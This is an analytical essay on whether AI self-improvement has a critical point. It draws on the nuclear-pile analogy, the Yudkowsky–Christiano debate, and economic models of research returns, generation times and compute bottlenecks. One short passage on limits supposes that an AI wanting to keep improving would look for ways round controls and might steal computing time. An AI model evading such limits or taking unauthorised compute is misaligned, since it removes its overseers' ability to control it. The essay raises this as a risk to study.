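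Thorstad's objection shows that the yield might not rise, but it doesn't show whether it rises or falls. Suppose a lab doubles the efficiency of its AI systems in 12 months, and this doubles the speed of its research. If the next doubling takes three times as much work, it will take 18 months, and progress will slow down. If it takes one and a half times as much work, it will take nine months, and progress will speed up. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, so finding out whether there is a threshold, and where, requires measuring how quickly they get harder to find.

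### Just below 1 and just above it

Christiano writes in his essay that before any AI is great at self-improvement, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replies in Yudkowsky and Christiano that feedback loops don't work that way, because there is a "very huge gap in output behavior" between multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. He agrees that there was an almost-critical pile before the first critical one, but says it came only an hour before and was no use as a source of power.

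A pile just below the threshold and one just above it end up far apart, but only after many generations. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and no outside source, then after 100 generations it has about 905 with a k of 0.999, and 1,105 with a k of 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first pile has none and the second has about 22 million. Each generation in the Chicago pile took about a tenth of a second or less, so the difference appeared quickly, but a new AI system can take months to develop. The table shows how long the number of improvements per generation would take to double if the yield stayed constant.

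| Yield | One generation every six months | One generation every week | One generation every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 347 years | 13 years | 29 days |
| 1.1 | 3.6 years | 51 days | 7 hours |
| 1.5 | 10 months | 12 days | 1.7 hours |

With a yield of 1.001 and a generation every six months, nobody would notice that AI research had passed a threshold. For the change to be sudden, the yield would have to rise well above 1, or generations would have to be very short. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer quick returns. In his example, an investment that multiplies your money by 100 in a year is far worse than one that multiplies it by 1.001 in an hour, if you can keep reinvesting. Over a year, the hourly investment would multiply your money by more than 6,000. But an AI can't keep making one-hour improvements for a year unless there are thousands of them to find.

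Christiano accepts that AI will speed up AI research, and that the process may become very fast. He expects AI to double the whole field's productivity at some point, then double it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. He rejects the idea that AI contributes almost nothing until it suddenly takes over. He says AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not when it is already millions of times faster. If one system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and would already have done so.

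This argument works if the yield rises gradually. If one discovery raised it from 0.5 to 1.5, no earlier system could take off in a month. Yudkowsky thinks such discoveries are possible and names several ways they might happen, including one where a system is simply the first to exceed a multiplication factor of 1. Christiano told him he thought those models were "bonkers" and would love to bet against them. But they had trouble finding a bet that would settle the matter before an explosion, because under Yudkowsky's view, AI could look fairly ordinary until then.

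### The source, the geometry and the control rods

Human researchers are the closest thing AI has to an outside neutron source, but they direct the work as well as supplying improvements, because they decide which experiments to run and what counts as success. They also become more productive as AI tools improve, so it is hard to separate their contribution from that of the AI feedback loop.

The geometry of a pile corresponds loosely to how people organise research. A lab that splits its researchers into isolated teams may lose ideas that other teams could have used, much as a badly arranged pile wastes neutrons. But when an idea leaks from one lab to another, the first lab still has it. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson lists information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together, because the others can copy whoever is ahead. Leaks might therefore make a chain reaction less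 likely within one company but more likely across the whole industry.

New chips resemble delayed neutrons because they have to be designed and manufactured, while software improvements can take effect quickly. An AI that could keep improving itself without waiting for new chips would be what Yudkowsky calls "prompt critical", which is close to a software intelligence explosion. If self-improvement could sustain itself only with new chips, it could grow no faster than companies could make them.

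Control rods correspond to anything that deliberately limits the process, such as a cap on a lab's chips or a rule that people must approve every experiment. Yudkowsky points out that a rational agent, unlike uranium bricks, will usually look for a way round an obstacle. An AI that wanted to keep improving might steal computing time. People can undermine the limits too, since a lab that holds back its own research may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

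Control rods also allow a reaction to start more suddenly than the slow construction of a pile would suggest. Fermi's team built the pile slightly past its critical size with cadmium rods in place, then pulled them out. Christiano similarly thinks a sudden AI takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started. The systems would have become capable enough while the limits were in place.

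### The leap from TNT to the atomic bomb

The 4,500-fold leap in explosive power in the 1940s doesn't support any of this. Grace distinguishes that leap from the chain reaction inside a pile. Older explosives also used chain reactions, so chain reactions alone can't explain the leap.

She argues that critical mass explains only a tiny part of the jump. It could have stopped anyone from building a weak nuclear weapon first, but nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had become stronger gradually over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

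In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky lists fission weapons as a sudden advance, alongside humans, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Fission weapons are a fair example of a technology that improved abruptly, but they don't show that AI research has a critical point. The pile is the relevant comparison for that question.

| Part of the pile | Closest counterpart in AI | Does it carry over? |
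|---|---|---|
| Neutrons produce more neutrons | Improvements help people and AI systems make more improvements | Yes, although improvements aren't used up |
| An outside source keeps a subcritical pile active | Human researchers | Yes, and AI can do most of the work while still depending on them |
| Behaviour changes greatly at a k of 1 | A yield of 1 | Yes over many generations, but the change may be too slow to notice |
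| Delayed neutrons slow the reaction | Waiting for new chips | Loosely |
| Neutrons are all alike | Improvements of very different sizes | No, unless researchers find a common unit |
| Leakage falls as the pile grows | Ideas get harder to find | No, because this problem probably gets worse |
| Uranium and neutrons are separate quantities | Intelligence both grows and sets its own pace | Not in simple models, where fire is closer |
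| Control rods stay where people put them | Limits on chips or on the use of AI | Not reliably, since AI systems or rival labs may get round them |
| Adding uranium raises k | More capable AI raises the yield | Unknown |
| Fermi could predict the critical layer | The capability at which the yield passes 1 | Unknown |

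## The condition under which AI improvement sustains itself

Economists who model AI research compare how fast algorithmic efficiency grows with how fast research effort grows, rather than counting individual improvements. Their models also have a critical point. AI progress keeps accelerating on its own if better software adds research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

### How research effort turns into progress

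Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, both use a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones's model can explain why economies grew at a fairly steady rate in the twentieth century while the number of researchers multiplied. It assumes that each advance takes more effort than the last. Applied to AI, it is

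dE/dt = c × L^λ × E^(1−β)

where "^" means "to the power of". E is algorithmic efficiency, dE/dt is how fast it rises, L is research effort, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ accounts for the effort lost when many researchers work at once, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a higher β, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one harder by a larger factor.

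Dividing both sides by E gives the growth rate of efficiency, c × L^λ / E^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, c × L^λ is constant while E^β grows, so the growth rate falls. With λ and β both equal to 1, if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. A lab can keep efficiency growing at a steady rate only by adding researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to grow steadily.

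The growth rate stays steady when L^λ grows at the same rate as E^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, defines r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The two definitions agree when effort grows at a steady rate, because cumulative effort then doubles as often as current effort. Forethought also counts gains in ability, treating software as having doubled when AI's total intellectual output rises as much as it would if efficiency doubled.

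Nobody has proved that AI research follows this pattern. Forethought's theoretical argument is that a field contains many separate problems of widely varying difficulty, so each doubling of total work solves a similar number of them. Its empirical argument is that the costs of transistors and solar panels fell for several decades by a fairly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. But manufacturers also learn by making things, which isn't the same as research, and Forethought concedes that most of its evidence is speculative or indirect.

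### When AI supplies the effort

Suppose AI systems take over all the research and the lab buys no more chips. Since the same chips can run more AI researchers as efficiency rises, research effort is the amount of hardware, H, multiplied by efficiency. Substituting H × E for L gives

dE/dt = c × H^λ × E^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes c × H^λ × E^(λ−β). A rise in efficiency now has two effects on the growth rate. It supplies more researchers, which raises the rate, and it leaves harder ideas to find, which lowers it. The extra researchers win if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r is greater than 1.

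Economists usually express this as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Here the total elasticity is the exponent 1+λ−β. If efficiency rises by 1 per cent, dE/dt rises by about 1+λ−β per cent, counting both the extra researchers and the harder ideas. There are three possibilities:

- If the total elasticity is below 1, r is below 1. The growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and progress fizzles out.
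- If the total elasticity is exactly 1, r is exactly 1. The growth rate stays the same, so efficiency grows exponentially.
- If the total elasticity is above 1, r is above 1. The growth rate keeps rising, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

An r of exactly 1 looks very unlikely, but Forethought suggests that people might keep r close to 1. They could add barriers when AI progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the Covid pandemic.

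Both r and k have a critical value of 1, but the closest counterpart to the neutron count is the speed of software progress, not the quality of the software. When k is exactly 1, the number of neutrons stays the same, whereas when r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same and efficiency keeps doubling. If r is below 1, software still improves, but at a declining rate.

The same mathematics appears in models of the whole economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains that standard models in which research drives growth generally produce explosive growth once people can reinvest output to get more labour. Human workers take decades to raise and educate, so people can't do this now, but they could with AI systems that replaced those workers.

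### Three worked cases

To see how much r matters, suppose hardware is fixed, AI does all the research, and nothing is lost by working in parallel (λ = 1). Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

At an r of 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last and takes 1.19 times as long. At an r of 1.2, each needs 1.78 times as much and takes 0.89 times as long. At an r of 2, each needs 1.41 times as much and takes 0.71 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 100 days, with an r of 1 for comparison.

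| r | First five doublings (days) | Time for 10 doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100, 119, 141, 168, 200 | 2,461 days | No limit |
| 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1,000 days | No limit |
| 1.2 | 100, 89, 79, 71, 63 | 628 days | 917 days |
| 2 | 100, 71, 50, 35, 25 | 331 days | 341 days |

At an r of 1.2, the first doubling of efficiency takes 100 days, and the endless series of doublings after it takes about 817 days in total. Progress is unremarkable for much of that time. Halfway through the full 917 days, efficiency has doubled six times, to 64 times its starting level. By day 825 it has reached a million times that starting level.

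The pace of improvement changes smoothly as r passes 1. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the tenth takes 139 days at an r of 0.95 and 74 days at an r of 1.05. In both cases, efficiency has grown about 500-fold by the time the tenth doubling starts. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from the first few doublings.

Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when AI first takes over the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slows substantially.

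These cases are too fast because they assume that nothing is lost by working in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, people usually apply the model by checking whether the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. If it has, they infer that an automated loop would explode. In the Jones model, losses from parallel work don't change that inference, because they have already slowed the historical growth, but they do slow the explosion. With an r of 1.2, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 means that each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last instead of 0.89, and the whole series takes about 18 times as long as the first doubling instead of nine.

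### What the infinity means

With an r of 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency on day 917. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes this will happen. An r of 1.2 can't last forever. Forethought points out that r would be zero once software reached the physical limits of what it can do with fixed hardware, since further research wouldn't help. But if those limits are far away, the equation might fit for only two years and still cover a millionfold improvement, which an exponential curve would badly underestimate.

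The date is also very sensitive to the assumptions. Reducing r from 1.2 to 1.1 delays it from day 917 to about day 1,640. Buying more chips would make it earlier, and if r fell as the research advanced, there might be no such date.

The model describes a growing number of AI researchers, none of whom has to be cleverer than the first, so infinite efficiency would not mean infinite intelligence. Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more precise name. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited computation would make today's kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and the models' performance might level off on problems without such a check.

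Some measures of AI can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's failures, which becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes, even though its reliability has only risen to 100 per cent. He says the same of a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the longest tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or at anything else the test leaves out.

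### When people still do part of the research

The condition that r must be greater than 1 applies once AI does all the research. For the period before that, Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three terms is greater than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency

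The **return to research**, r, is the percentage by which a permanent 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency above what it would otherwise have been. Cunningham and colleagues show that when efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The **response of research effort to AI capability** is the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI systems become 1 per cent more capable. Total effort includes people, AI systems and the computing power used for experiments. If AI could write code but people still had to choose every experiment, the response would be small. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the hardest term to measure, because it depends on how much a better model helps real research rather than how much higher it scores on tests.

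The **response of AI capability to efficiency** is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If a more efficient training method has the same effect as using more chips with the old method, researchers can estimate this response from how much models have improved with more training computation.

Together, these terms trace a gain through one pass of the feedback loop. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes AI more capable, which increases research effort, which raises efficiency again. If this second rise is more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates. The product of the terms is therefore the closest thing AI research has to k. Capability has no natural unit, but the product doesn't depend on the scale chosen, because any change of scale that raises one of the last two terms lowers the other by the same factor.

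Suppose r is 1.5 and a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes AI 1 per cent more capable. If that gain increases research effort by 0.5 per cent, the product is 0.75, and growth in AI progress still depends on outside inputs. If AI later takes over more of the work and the same gain increases effort by 0.8 per cent, the product rises to 1.2. The lab has then crossed the threshold, even though r hasn't changed and people still contribute to the research.

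If better software only provides more copies of the same AI researcher, the product of the last two terms can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when AI supplies all the research effort. The condition is then that r is greater than 1. Before full automation, a high r can make up for the research effort AI doesn't yet supply. If r is 2, the product of the last two terms must exceed 0.5, and if r is 1.2, it must exceed about 0.83. If r is below 1, extra copies can't sustain acceleration even if AI does all the research, but better AI researchers might. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the product of all three terms is currently below 1 and rising.

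Passing 1 doesn't guarantee that the acceleration will last. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the process than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step ends up needing no computation, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress could speed up while AI improves that step, then stall until it can improve the other.

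Progress could also accelerate without making AI much more useful outside AI research, because the loop needs only the abilities that help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, rapid improvement is more likely in abilities that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in all abilities. But a system that excelled at narrow research might discover a way to make models learn much faster from new experiences, which could improve their other abilities too.

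So far the amount of hardware has been fixed, but better AI earns money that a lab can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these economic loops add to the strength of the software loop, so several loops can sustain acceleration together even if each is too weak alone. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 and economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would have a total strength of 1.1.

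Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of several research sectors that draw on each other's discoveries. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to recent AI trends, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This result suggests that the software condition is too demanding as a test of whether AI progress could accelerate at all, although loops that depend on new chips would probably be slower.

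### Generation time

In all these equations, an improvement starts helping with research immediately. In practice, a lab may have to train a new model first, which can take months. Ord argues that most models of AI progress leave out this delay, the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound takes that long to travel between them.

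Generation times in AI vary widely. In Ord's examples, an AI system could improve its scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task) in seconds, find a better way to do the main stage of training in months, or develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines in decades. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise finds the shortest delays in the software loop, where a lab has to train new models, and the longest in chip production, where companies have to build new factories.

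Suppose each generation of AI has an efficiency equal to the previous generation's efficiency plus its square. Starting from 1, efficiency goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If a generation takes six months, reaching that level takes two and a half years. This growth is much faster than exponential, but efficiency is still finite on every date, because only finitely many generations come before it and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous version of the same rule, where every tiny gain immediately speeds up further gains, efficiency becomes infinite after six months, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

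Growth can therefore reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many generations fit in before then. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Generation times that halve each time meet the condition because their total is finite. If the nth generation takes 12/n months, the times also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit.

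The gains must also add up to more than any fixed limit, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition. They can get smaller with each generation, as long as they don't shrink too quickly. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both conditions hold. Even enormous gains in each generation can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

He concludes that infinite growth is harder to reach than the economic models suggest, and that growth faster than exponential but finite at every date should be the default expectation. Such growth is also possible in continuous models. For example, AI researchers might learn from each other, so that each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows and progress is proportional to E × log E. The total elasticity is then about 1.14 when E is a thousand and 1.07 when E is a million. Progress accelerates forever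 because the elasticity stays above 1, but the elasticity approaches 1 so quickly that efficiency is never infinite at any date. Continuous models produce this kind of growth only when the forces involved are in an unusual balance, whereas models with a fixed generation time produce it whenever progress accelerates at all.

How much this matters depends on how short generations can become. Forethought argues that the need to train new models would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. For instance, if a lab makes training 30 times more efficient, it could use part of the gain to train a system effectively ten times larger and the rest to finish in a third of the time. If each training run is shorter than the last, the delay could in principle shrink towards zero.

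Ord thinks it is very unlikely that generation times can shrink that far, because he expects each loop to have some minimum duration. He also thinks the quick loops would soon run out of improvements if they ran alone. For example, an AI that repeatedly rewrote its scaffold without changing the model inside it would probably stop getting much better. He is persuasive that a minimum exists, but neither he nor Forethought can say whether the shortest generation would be months, days or hours.

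If each generation takes at least 30 days, a higher r makes the continuous model unreliable sooner. In the worked cases, the first doubling to take less than 30 days is the twelfth at an r of 1.2, after efficiency has grown about 2,000-fold, and the fifth at an r of 2, after it has grown 16-fold. From then on, each generation would have to more than double efficiency to match the equation.

Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. Progress is roughly exponential while people do the research. It accelerates as AI takes over and generation times fall. Once generation times can't fall any further, progress becomes exponential again but much faster, provided that each generation improves on the last by about the same percentage. Finally, it levels off as the systems approach some limit. On this view, the acceleration is temporary even if the research goes well.

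His argument also implies a limit to what a lab could learn by watching its own progress. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Growth is accelerating, but if the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite on every date. To tell whether growth is heading for infinity, the lab would have to know how the measure will grow at levels that no AI has yet reached. A measured elasticity above 1 is therefore only limited evidence of an explosion. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring labs to report their generation times as well.

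But progress can be very fast without heading for infinity, or even accelerating. If a lab cut its generation time to a week and could go no lower, and each generation were 10 per cent more efficient than the last, efficiency would double about every seven weeks and grow roughly 140-fold in a year.

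## Whether the threshold is a fixed level of ability

Self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much a gain in AI speeds up research relative to how much harder the next gain becomes. Neither of these is an amount of intelligence. A very capable AI system could fail to sustain acceleration if few good ideas remained, while a weaker one could sustain it in a field with many easy improvements left. A lab with particular chips and methods might still cross the threshold at a particular level of ability, but another lab could cross it at a different level, or never.

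### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues this directly. He models the whole organisation that produces AI, including its human researchers and computers, and measures its capability by how cheaply it can complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. In his model,

speed of progress = baseline speed × ease of the next improvement × boost from AI

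The baseline speed depends on such things as staff and funding. The boost grows with capability, by an amount Burtsev calls the recursive gain. This is the percentage by which a small rise in capability would increase research productivity if the lab could use it fully. In practice, only a fraction of the gain survives testing and deployment and helps to build the next system. Meanwhile, the research frontier hardens, which means that the same rise in capability leaves harder ideas to find. He combines these in a reproduction number:

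reproduction number = recursive gain × fraction that survives ÷ hardening

A lab can cross the threshold without changing its AI models. Suppose an improvement could make research 2 per cent more productive, half of that gain survives, and the next improvement becomes 1.5 per cent harder to find. The reproduction number is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, and the effects of the improvement fade. If the lab then speeds up its testing so that 80 per cent of the gain survives, the number rises to 1.07, which crosses the threshold, and the effects grow.

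The condition matches the one in the last section. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware and nothing is lost, the recursive gain is the exponent λ and the hardening is β, so the reproduction number is λ/β, which is r.

### Why speed is a poor guide

Hiring more people raises the baseline speed, but the lab also uses up its easy ideas faster, so the reproduction number stays the same. Progress can therefore be very fast and still subcritical. In the simplest model from the last section, a lab with an r of 0.8 whose first doubling of efficiency takes two months completes ten doublings in about four years. A lab with an r of 1.2 whose first doubling takes two years needs more than 12 years, although it is the only one of the two that is accelerating.

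A supercritical lab can also look ordinary because improvements take time to lead to better research. If one of two identical labs gets a small head start, its lead grows when the reproduction number is above 1. Burtsev shows that the lead's growth rate can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay, however much research the labs do. With a half-year delay, the lead takes at least seven years to double if the reproduction number is 1.05, but it could double in ten months if the number is 1.5.

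He illustrates the possibilities with five scenarios, using a scale on which 0 is today's capability and 1 is the limit of present research methods. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at a chosen set of tasks, is at 0.5. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance at those tasks, is at 0.8. In the scenario without feedback from AI, AGI arrives in 2050, a date he chose to match surveys of experts. The other four scenarios differ only in the size of the recursive gain. His formula gives the peak reproduction number for each scenario.

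| Scenario | Recursive gain | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the smooth scaling scenario, the process never comes close to criticality, but AI feedback still makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier. In the weakly supercritical scenario, the reproduction number is above 1 only while capability rises from about 0.11 to 0.30, and it falls below 1 well before AGI.

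Burtsev says that no direct measurements constrain the recursive gain, the surviving fraction or the hardening, and that he chose values to produce different kinds of behaviour. The dates are therefore not forecasts. In the last row, research has to run 160 times as fast on average to cover in 0.45 years what would otherwise take 72. That interval is shorter than the half-year delay he assumes, so all the speed has to come from improvements made before AI reaches the first marker, AGI.

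### Several labs together

A group of labs can be supercritical even when no single lab is. Suppose each improvement at any of three labs leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.2 at each of the other two, which read its papers and hire its staff. Each lab then has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, while the group has a reproduction number of 1.1.

When the labs are unequal, Burtsev puts these numbers in a table with a row and a column for each lab. The table's largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number of the whole network, the factor by which improvements multiply on each pass through the network once their distribution among the labs is stable.

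Burtsev compares an open network with a closed one. In the open network, three labs are each subcritical but learn a lot from one another. In the closed one, the leading lab is exactly critical and shares little. The open network does a fifth less baseline research and has a longer delay, but it takes 2.8 years to go from AGI to ASI, compared with 6.1 for the closed one. In a third scenario, rival blocs do more research but exchange ideas slowly. This scenario reaches AGI first, after about nine years, and ASI about four and a half years later. He chose these values for illustration too.

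His network may make joint criticality look easier to reach than it is. In his equations, ideas get harder for a lab to find only as that lab advances. If all the labs draw on the same stock of ideas, a discovery at one also leaves fewer for the others, and the joint number is lower. Even so, a lab could correctly find that its own feedback loop is subcritical when the industry as a whole is not subcritical.

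### Where a level of ability still matters

Ability still matters. An AI system that can run a whole research project adds much more to research than one that can only complete lines of code, so the gain from each further improvement probably rises as AI takes over more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain rises faster than ideas get harder to find, the reproduction number will pass 1 at some level of ability.

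The threshold is a fixed level of ability only for given hardware, methods and organisation. In Burtsev's scenarios, the surviving fraction rises with capability. With a recursive gain of 3, the reproduction number passes 1 at a capability of about 0.11. With a gain of 6, it is above 1 from the start, and with a gain of 0.5, it never reaches 1. Similarly, the critical layer in Fermi's pile was the 56th, but it would have been an earlier one if the graphite had been purer.

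There is also no critical level if ability has a constant effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that each 1 per cent advance in AI technology shrinks the share of research tasks only people can do by a fixed percentage. In his model, whether the explosion sustains itself depends on how fast that share shrinks, and no particular share is critical.

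A lab could therefore estimate its own critical level of ability, but it would have to revise the estimate whenever it bought chips, changed its training methods or gave its AI systems more authority. A regulator couldn't apply one lab's figure to every other lab.

### A kind of ability instead of an amount

The threshold may be a particular skill. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that AI needs introspection, meaning the ability to simulate its own operations and work out what to change. They take the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines. He thought there was a critical size of "complication" below which machines could build only simpler ones. Above it, they could build equally or more complex ones, and the process could become "explosive".

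Von Neumann never defined complication precisely, and nobody has a single measure of it for language models. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the threshold as a system's ability to form, read and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever part of itself it is improving. Von Neumann's self-copying machine had such a description on a tape. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own source code, and Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct an introspective program. They suggest that introspection may be necessary for fully autonomous self-improvement, and they find no evidence that today's language models have it in this complete sense.

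Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't seem to require an AI system that fully understands itself or works without people. AI engineers keep improving language models without fully understanding how they work, by changing the training method and testing the result. An AI system could do the same. It could also read the files that hold its own code and parameters, as an engineer can, without any special insight into itself. People can remain part of a self-sustaining process, as long as it doesn't depend on adding more of them.

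Introspection would not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement, so even a system with a perfect description of itself would need experiments to find good changes. Those changes could still become harder to find.

A lack of reliable feedback explains their evidence at least as well. They cite work in which language models that revise their own answers without an outside check stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse. Much AI research does have such feedback, since a lab can measure whether a new program runs faster or a new model makes fewer errors. The ability to judge one's own work may matter a great deal where no such test exists, for example in choosing a research direction, but it would affect how much of the recursive gain remains rather than set a separate threshold.

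### Experiments need chips

An AI research process that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. The most obvious reason is a limited number of chips for experiments. AI systems can propose ideas much faster than people can, but if a lab can test only a fixed number of them, most of the extra proposals will have to wait.

The outcome depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, enough careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits how far extra labour can raise research effort. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs currently matter equally, ten times as much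 labour multiplies research effort by 1.8, a hundred times as much multiplies it by 1.98, and no amount can more than double it.

When AI first takes over the labour, research effort jumps towards the ceiling and progress speeds up. After that, effort hardly grows while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again. Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion in which research effort stays below the ceiling would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. They consider this fairly implausible because, if it were true, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

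Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the staff, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got conflicting results. When they treated raw computation as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they instead used the number of experiments at close to the size of the largest models, it was −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

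Both answers come from the same history. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought more of it per employee, as if they were replacing labour with compute. But the largest models also grew, so experiments close to their size became more expensive relative to wages.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the labs spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the labs spent on training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A more recent estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong fraction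 wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way, the first estimate fell to 0.89, which is below 1 and so slightly too low for an explosion.

Much depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If a lab can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A fixed improvement would raise the ceiling only once, but AI that kept getting better at designing small experiments could keep raising it.

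### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms help a lab much more if it trains large models. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher accuracy. By contrast, when they compared two common methods of adjusting a model's numbers during training, the better method had about the same advantage at every size they tested.

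If most important discoveries resemble the transformer, better algorithms can't substitute for more chips indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but quality above the level of training compute has no effect. Suppose a lab has 100 units of training compute and AI researchers improve its algorithms from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If they then improve the algorithms from 100 to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until the lab gets more chips.

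The evidence could instead reflect what labs were looking for. They have been buying more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for improvements that work at the current scale. Nobody knows how many of those exist, because few people have had a reason to search for them.

### Data

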